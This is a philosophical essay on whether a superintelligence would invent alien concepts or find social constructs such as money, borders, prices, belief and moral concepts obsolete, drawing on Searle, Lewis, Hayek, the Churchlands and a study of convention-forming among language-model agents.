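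It is less clear that people couldn't learn the new concepts. A design can baffle people who lack the theory behind it. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people in the thirteenth century who were shown the design of an air conditioner still wouldn't have understood why the air came out cold, because they didn't know the physical laws it relies on. But students with much the same brains now learn those laws at school, so the example doesn't show that people could never learn a superintelligence's theory, though it might take them years. They would be permanently unable to learn it only if it depended on concepts that don't fit in a human mind, however good the teaching.

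#### Purpose-made concepts

Some concepts depend on a mind's projects, and the structure of the world does little to determine them. A superintelligence with projects of its own would invent concepts to suit those projects. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that it would do this constantly, in areas people have never thought about.

Most of these concepts may not be hard to explain in human terms, just as a beginner can learn what a pawn is in a few minutes by learning how it moves. But there could be too many of them, changing too quickly, for people to keep up. For example, a system might invent a thousand temporary categories to schedule one afternoon's work and discard them by evening. It could explain any one of them to an engineer, but the engineer couldn't learn them all before the system stopped using them.

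## Whether social constructs would become obsolete for a superior intelligence

A superintelligence with its own projects would invent concepts to suit them, but it would also encounter many that people had already made, including social constructs. These are categories or institutions, such as money, marriage and national borders, that exist because people collectively treat things in a certain way. If people rely on social constructs only because human minds are limited, a much better mind might have no use for them.

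### What makes a banknote money

A knife cuts because it is hard and sharp, but a ten-dollar bill has no physical feature that would make a baker accept it for bread. The bill works as money in the United States because people accept that kind of paper as money. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle explains this kind of fact with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For the bill, X is a piece of paper from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, Y is money and C is the United States.

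A bill can be money without people accepting it individually. In one of Searle's examples, a bill falls through a crack in the floor of the printing works and is still money, though nobody will ever think about it. A forgery isn't money, even if it is physically identical to a real bill, because it didn't come from an authorised source.

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) divides Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C", into two rules. For money, the base rule states what counts as money, and the status rule states what money is for, which is exchange. Medieval Finland used squirrel pelts as money, so it had a different base rule but the same status rule. Critics of the formula point out that much of today's money is only an entry in a bank's computer, with no obvious X. Searle replied that he meant the formula as a mnemonic, not a definition.

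People often change in response to how others classify them, whereas an electron is unaffected by being called an electron. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect in *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), and he calls the people classified "moving targets". Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Their first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Having many personalities had become part of the standard description of the disorder, so therapists looked for more of them. A superintelligence that published a better classification of people would probably change them too, and would then have to update the classification.

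People can also be wrong about which category they are using. In *What Are We Talking About?*, Haslanger (2005) gives the example of being "tardy" at her son's school. Officially, a child who arrived after the 8:25 bell was tardy. But on Wednesdays her son's teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, so a child who arrived at 8:40 was not tardy in practice. Haslanger calls the explicit, public version of a concept the manifest concept, and the version people follow in practice the operative concept. A mind would need the operative concept to predict which children would get into trouble.

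### What "obsolete" could mean

A social construct could become obsolete for an AI if the AI stopped reasoning with it. It could become obsolete for people if they no longer needed it, perhaps because they had enhanced their minds. Or the institution itself could end, as when a currency goes out of use.

A social construct can disappear while its concept remains useful. Nobody in Finland has paid with squirrel pelts for centuries, but historians still reason about that currency. Haslanger defines races and genders by people's positions in systems of privilege and subordination, so she thinks a just society would have neither. Its members wouldn't need these concepts to describe themselves, but they would probably need them to understand the past, just as historians of the United States need the concept of a spinster. Conversely, a construct can persist when an AI doesn't use its concept.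 People would go on marrying even if an AI could design bridges without ever using the concept of marriage.

The cause of obsolescence also matters. Better knowledge might show that a construct rests on a mistake, more computing power might make a simplification unnecessary, or people's needs might change, as they did when railways put coaching inns out of business. A superintelligence would have more knowledge and computing power by definition, but it would change people's needs only through its actions.

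### Witches, money and borders

Better knowledge is a good reason to stop explaining things by witchcraft. No one can ruin a harvest with a curse, so a superintelligence investigating a failed crop would look at the weather and the soil. Britain's Witchcraft Act of 1735 replaced the crime of witchcraft with the offence of claiming magical powers.

Being called a witch had real effects, since courts in early modern Europe executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. Diaz-Leon (2012), in *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, describes a parallel dispute about race. Error theorists hold that a term such as "race" applies to nothing, while social constructionists hold that it refers to a social kind. For witches, both views are partly right. Nobody was a witch in the sense the accusers intended, but many people were treated as witches by their neighbours, and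 the trials cannot be explained without that category. A superintelligence would therefore still use the concept to explain how people behaved, though not to explain harvests.

Money is different because it doesn't depend on a mistake that a superintelligence could expose. Economists know that a banknote is valuable only because people accept it, and they still use money. Knowledge could undermine money only by giving people a reason to stop accepting it, for example by showing that their government was about to print much more.

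More computing power is a better reason to think that money could become unnecessary. *Money Is Memory* (1998), by the economist Narayana Kocherlakota, proved that in several standard models, a complete shared record of everyone's past dealings would let people achieve anything they can achieve with money. A coin is roughly evidence that its holder has given others more than they have given back. With this record, a baker could look up a customer and decide whether she had done enough for others to deserve a loaf. A superintelligence could easily keep such a record for a whole society. But people would still have to agree that a good record counts as a claim on bread, so they would have replaced one social construct with another.

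If goods became so plentiful that people could take what they wanted, they might stop using money for bread. They would still need some way to decide who gets a house on a particular beach, because greater intelligence wouldn't create more space there.

A border can begin as a physical barrier. Searle imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall slowly decays into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but people still treat it as the boundary. In Baarle, the border between Belgium and the Netherlands runs through houses and shops. Nothing about a shop's floor reveals where the border is, but the border determines which country's police have authority on each side of the room.

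The fact that people invented a border gives nobody a reason to ignore it. More computing power could make territory less important, though, because a border is partly a simple way to decide which laws apply to whom. In parts of early medieval Europe, Franks, Burgundians and Romans lived side by side, each under the law of their own people. A superintelligence could keep track of a separate set of rules for every person. But neighbours also need to know which rules to expect one another to follow, which would be very hard unless they all constantly consulted the system. Borders also determine who votes and who collects taxes. People disagree about these questions because they want different things, so better calculation wouldn't necessarily end the disagreement.

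### The argument that a better mind could do without them

The general case for obsolescence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Social constructs are shortcuts that limited minds use to coordinate with one another.
2. A superior mind would not have the limits that make these shortcuts necessary.
3. A superior mind could therefore do without social constructs.

The first premise is partly true. Hindriks and Guala argue that people could in principle drop words like "money" and "property" and still follow exactly the same rules. Suppose a country has a rule that whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to use it. People can use the word "property" to split this into two rules: land is the property of whoever first occupies it, and owners have the right to use their property. People behave the same way with or without the word, and its main advantage is what Hindriks and Guala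 call economy of thought.

The concept of money can greatly reduce the number of rules a person needs. If five kinds of thing count as money and people can do six things with money, such as settle a debt or pay a fine, someone with the concept needs 11 rules, five for what counts as money and six for what people can do with it. Someone without the concept needs a rule for each combination, which makes 30. A superintelligence could easily store even 30 million rules, but without the concept it would have to learn six new facts instead of one if a bank introduced a sixth kind of money.

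Social concepts do more than save storage. Dennett's Martian super-physicists can predict the stock market without shortcuts, but they miss what all the ways of placing the same share order have in common. Recognising that pattern helps with planning. Someone who understands orders knows at once that cutting a telephone line won't stop a determined broker, who can walk across the room, whereas the Martians would have to calculate that case separately. Any physical mind has to summarise, so a superintelligence that lived among people would have good reason to use the pattern too.

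This doesn't establish that a superintelligence would accept the institution. Searle denies that property can be reduced to rules of behaviour in the way Hindriks and Guala propose. In his view, a rule that tells people to use land if they arrived first doesn't give anyone a right to it. Institutions create rights and obligations, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house has a reason to turn up even if she would rather stay in bed. An AI could use the concept of a promise to predict very accurately that she will turn up, without regarding its own promises as reasons to do anything.

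### Conventions among equals

The second premise fails for coordination, because some coordination problems don't come from a lack of intelligence. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis discusses two people whose telephone call is cut off. If both ring back, both hear an engaged tone, and if both wait, nothing happens. Each is happy to do either, as long as the other does the opposite. A rule that the original caller rings back would solve their problem. Lewis defines a convention, roughly, as a regularity that everyone follows because they expect others to, when a different one would have worked about as well if everyone had followed it. His theory doesn't assume that people reason badly.

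Hindriks and Guala give a numerical example. Two strangers want to use the same field. If both try, they fight and each gets 0. Someone who uses the field alone gets 2, and someone who stays away gets 1 whatever the other does. Suppose that both reason perfectly but have no way to tell their roles apart. If both follow the same policy, the only stable one is to use the field at random half the time. They then fight in a quarter of cases and average 1 each. With a rule that whoever arrives first may use the field, they never fight, and if each is equally likely to arrive first, they average 1.5. Without such a rule, more intelligence wouldn't raise their average above 1, because they already reason perfectly.

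Identical minds can be especially bad at coordination problems such as deciding who should call back after a dropped call. If two copies of one program received the same inputs, both would call back or both would wait. They could break the tie with random numbers or serial numbers, but they would need a rule for what the numbers meant. Early Ethernet used a similar method. When two computers sent data over the same cable at once, each stopped and waited a random time before trying again.

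Superintelligences could also avoid some of these problems by reaching an agreement in a millisecond. But they would need a shared code to communicate, and the agreement would be a convention even if it lasted only a second. A single system that controlled everything would have nothing else to coordinate with, although its parts might still need rules for working together.

Following a convention doesn't always require a concept of it. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and the male that got there first nearly always keeps the patch after a short fight. They follow much the same rule as the strangers with the field, presumably without any concept of property. Hindriks and Guala don't call this an institution, because butterflies can't represent the rule or invent a different one. A superintelligence could do both, so Lewis's argument is good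 evidence that a society of superintelligences would have conventions and could think about them, but it gives no reason to expect those conventions to include money or national borders.

#### An experiment with language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models would form conventions without anyone choosing one for them. The groups usually had 24 agents, all running the same model. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention the rest of the group.

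With three of the four models, the group settled on a single letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Groups often preferred particular letters even when individual agents had shown no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Agents almost always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But their responses to some sequences of results depended on the letter involved, and by the third interaction they chose M about 56% of the time. Later interactions reinforced this preference. Testing a single agent would therefore not have revealed which convention the group was likely to adopt.

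Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to change a group's convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In an earlier experiment with people, it was about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may just have reproduced what their training data said about such games. When they described the setup to each of 14 models ten times, most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it. They also argue that the simulation made agreement easy because, after a match, it limited an agent's options to the letter that had matched.

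*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that the models all assumed they had a single partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. The reply also argues that a minority could not have changed an established convention if the agents had been following a memorised script.

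The reply is more convincing on the central result. Reading about coordination games can teach a model that repeating a choice that matched is sensible, but it can't determine which of ten letters a group will adopt. However, the models learned from human writing and the experimenters rewarded them for matching, so the result is weak evidence about whether a very different mind would want to coordinate. A shared letter is also much simpler than an institution with rights and obligations.

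### Prices and central planning

Prices are the hardest case for the view that social constructs would survive, because much of what prices do looks like calculation. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could have all the knowledge needed to run an economy, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and firms all over the world use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

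The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that socialist planners could find the right prices by trial and error. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that he would now simply put the equations into a computer, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He conceded that some economic problems might still be too complex for any computer, and planners would have to keep using markets for those.

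That limit is serious. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in a 2012 essay that, with standard methods, the computation needed to find an optimal plan can grow with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of goods. At that rate, a thousand times as many goods would require about 30 billion times as much computation. The number of goods also rises quickly once a planner counts the same loaf in two towns, or on two days, as separate goods. A superintelligence would have faster computers and probably better methods, and it could settle for a good but not optimal plan. Shalizi's figure is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that planning is impossible.

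A superintelligence that abolished markets would probably still have a use for the concept of a price, because even if it planned the economy successfully, it would calculate something very like prices. Suppose it has 100 kilograms of tin. Each kilogram used in solder is worth 5 points to the plan, but the economy needs only 40 kilograms for that purpose. Each kilogram used in food cans is worth 3 points. The best plan puts 40 kilograms into solder and 60 into cans, so one more kilogram of tin would add 3 points. If the supply falls to 30 kilograms, all of it should go into solder, and one more kilogram would add 5 points. Economists call this added value the shadow price of tin. It rises when tin becomes scarce, as a market price would, though nobody buys or sells anything.

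Hayek's followers have a better reply to Lange than that the equations are too hard to solve. They argue that much of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until people trade. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a discovery procedure. A canning firm might learn that a thinner coating of tin works just as well only because tin became expensive and somebody looked for savings. Before then, nobody could have told a planner this, however fast the planner's computer was.

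But a superintelligence might discover the thinner coating without waiting for the price to rise. Hayek's argument is therefore weaker against a planner that can also invent things than against one that only solves equations. The argument is stronger when applied to what people want. Someone may not know how much she values a holiday until she has to give something up for it, and if she expects the planner to act on her answer, she has a reason to exaggerate. A superintelligence might predict her choice better than she could, but she might reasonably object to having it choose for her.

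Whether superintelligences would still need prices depends more on the number of independent decision-makers than on intelligence. Companies already allocate most of their work internally without prices, as Ronald Coase observed in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), because managers can tell people what to do. A superintelligence could run a much larger organisation this way. If several superintelligences had different owners and aims, each would have private information and reasons to hide it. None could simulate an economy that contained others as complex as itself, so they would probably need prices or something that served the same purpose.

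### Whether belief and desire could go the same way

Searle explains money by what people accept, which depends on their beliefs and intentions. But some philosophers think beliefs may not exist. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland argued that our everyday practice of explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and desires is a theory, and probably a false one. He argued that it has hardly improved since ancient Greece and explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness. He thought neuroscience might replace it, as modern chemistry replaced phlogiston theory. Patricia Churchland defended a similar view in *Neurophilosophy* (1986).

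If they are right, better knowledge would make the concept of belief obsolete for much the same reason it made the concept of witchcraft obsolete. Paul Churchland also imagined people linking their brains directly, as a thick bundle of nerve fibres links the two halves of one brain. These people might coordinate without spoken language and without attributing beliefs to each other. This is one of the few detailed proposals for how enhanced humans could stop needing a concept that we all use now.

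The main reply is that everyday psychology works very well. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor observes that if a stranger phones and invites him to lecture in another city, and he agrees, the stranger can predict which airport he will be at and on which day. No one could predict that from the state of his neurons. Chemists could never make comparable predictions using phlogiston. Everyday psychology doesn't explain sleep, but it was never meant to, just as the concept of money was never meant to explain how paper burns.

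Another common but less convincing reply is that the Churchlands refute themselves, because anyone who argues that there are no beliefs must believe it. This objection assumes the theory that Paul Churchland is asking people to give up. He compares it to arguing that people who deny the existence of a vital spirit must have one, because they would otherwise be dead.

A superintelligence might well find a better theory of how brains produce behaviour. Belief and desire would then probably remain, like Newtonian gravity, as an approximation that works in ordinary cases. That would be enough for money and borders, which depend on people reliably treating certain things in certain ways. If "acceptance" turned out to be something other than belief, philosophers would need to revise Searle's explanation, but shops could still take banknotes.

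### Using words like "cruel" and "rude"

Concepts such as "cruel" and "rude" describe an action and also judge it. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). They may be harder for an outsider to apply than the concept of money. An anthropologist can learn what counts as money by watching what shopkeepers accept, but cruel actions don't look alike. A dentist can cause severe pain without being cruel, and someone can be cruel by staying silent for a moment when a friend needs an answer.

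John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that cruel actions might have nothing in common that an observer could recognise without understanding why they matter to people. An observer who had only memorised past examples would then not know how to apply the word "cruel" to a new case. If McDowell is right, a superintelligence couldn't learn to identify cruelty from physical descriptions alone and would also have to understand what people care about.

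But one can understand a concern without sharing it. Williams thought that a sympathetic observer could follow, and even anticipate, how a community uses such a concept without adopting the community's values. Philippa Foot gave an earlier example in *Moral Arguments* (1958), where she suggested that behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who thinks etiquette is nonsense can still see that pushing to the front of a queue meets this condition.

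Studies of psychopaths, who seem to lack the usual concern for others, offer some evidence on whether recognizing moral wrongs requires that concern. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths in British institutions, unlike other inmates, did not distinguish harming someone from breaking an ordinary rule, such as talking in class. They tended to say that both would be wrong even if the rules allowed them. Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues suspected that such people were trying to make a good impression, so in a 2012 study they told prisoners in advance that most people would consider half the actions on a list wrong even without a rule against them. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores were about as good as the others at picking these out. This suggests that people can sort moral cases without feeling much concern, but psychopaths grow up among other people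 and know what it is like to be hurt. A machine may have neither advantage, though it could learn from far more examples.

Unfamiliar cases are the hardest test of whether a superintelligence could do without concepts such as cruelty. Suppose someone deletes a simulated pet that a child has looked after for years. Most people have never thought about whether this is cruel, so there is no settled judgement for a machine to copy. A person might decide by asking how much the child cared and whether the pet could suffer. A superintelligence could instead predict what people would conclude after discussing it for a month, and its answer might be just as good.

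Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, takes a broader view, on which having a concept also involves how people respond to one another and coordinate, or refuse to. On this view, a system that labelled every cruel act correctly but never objected to one, or felt any need to apologise for its own, would have only part of the concept of cruelty. It could be using "cruel" only to predict when people would be angry.
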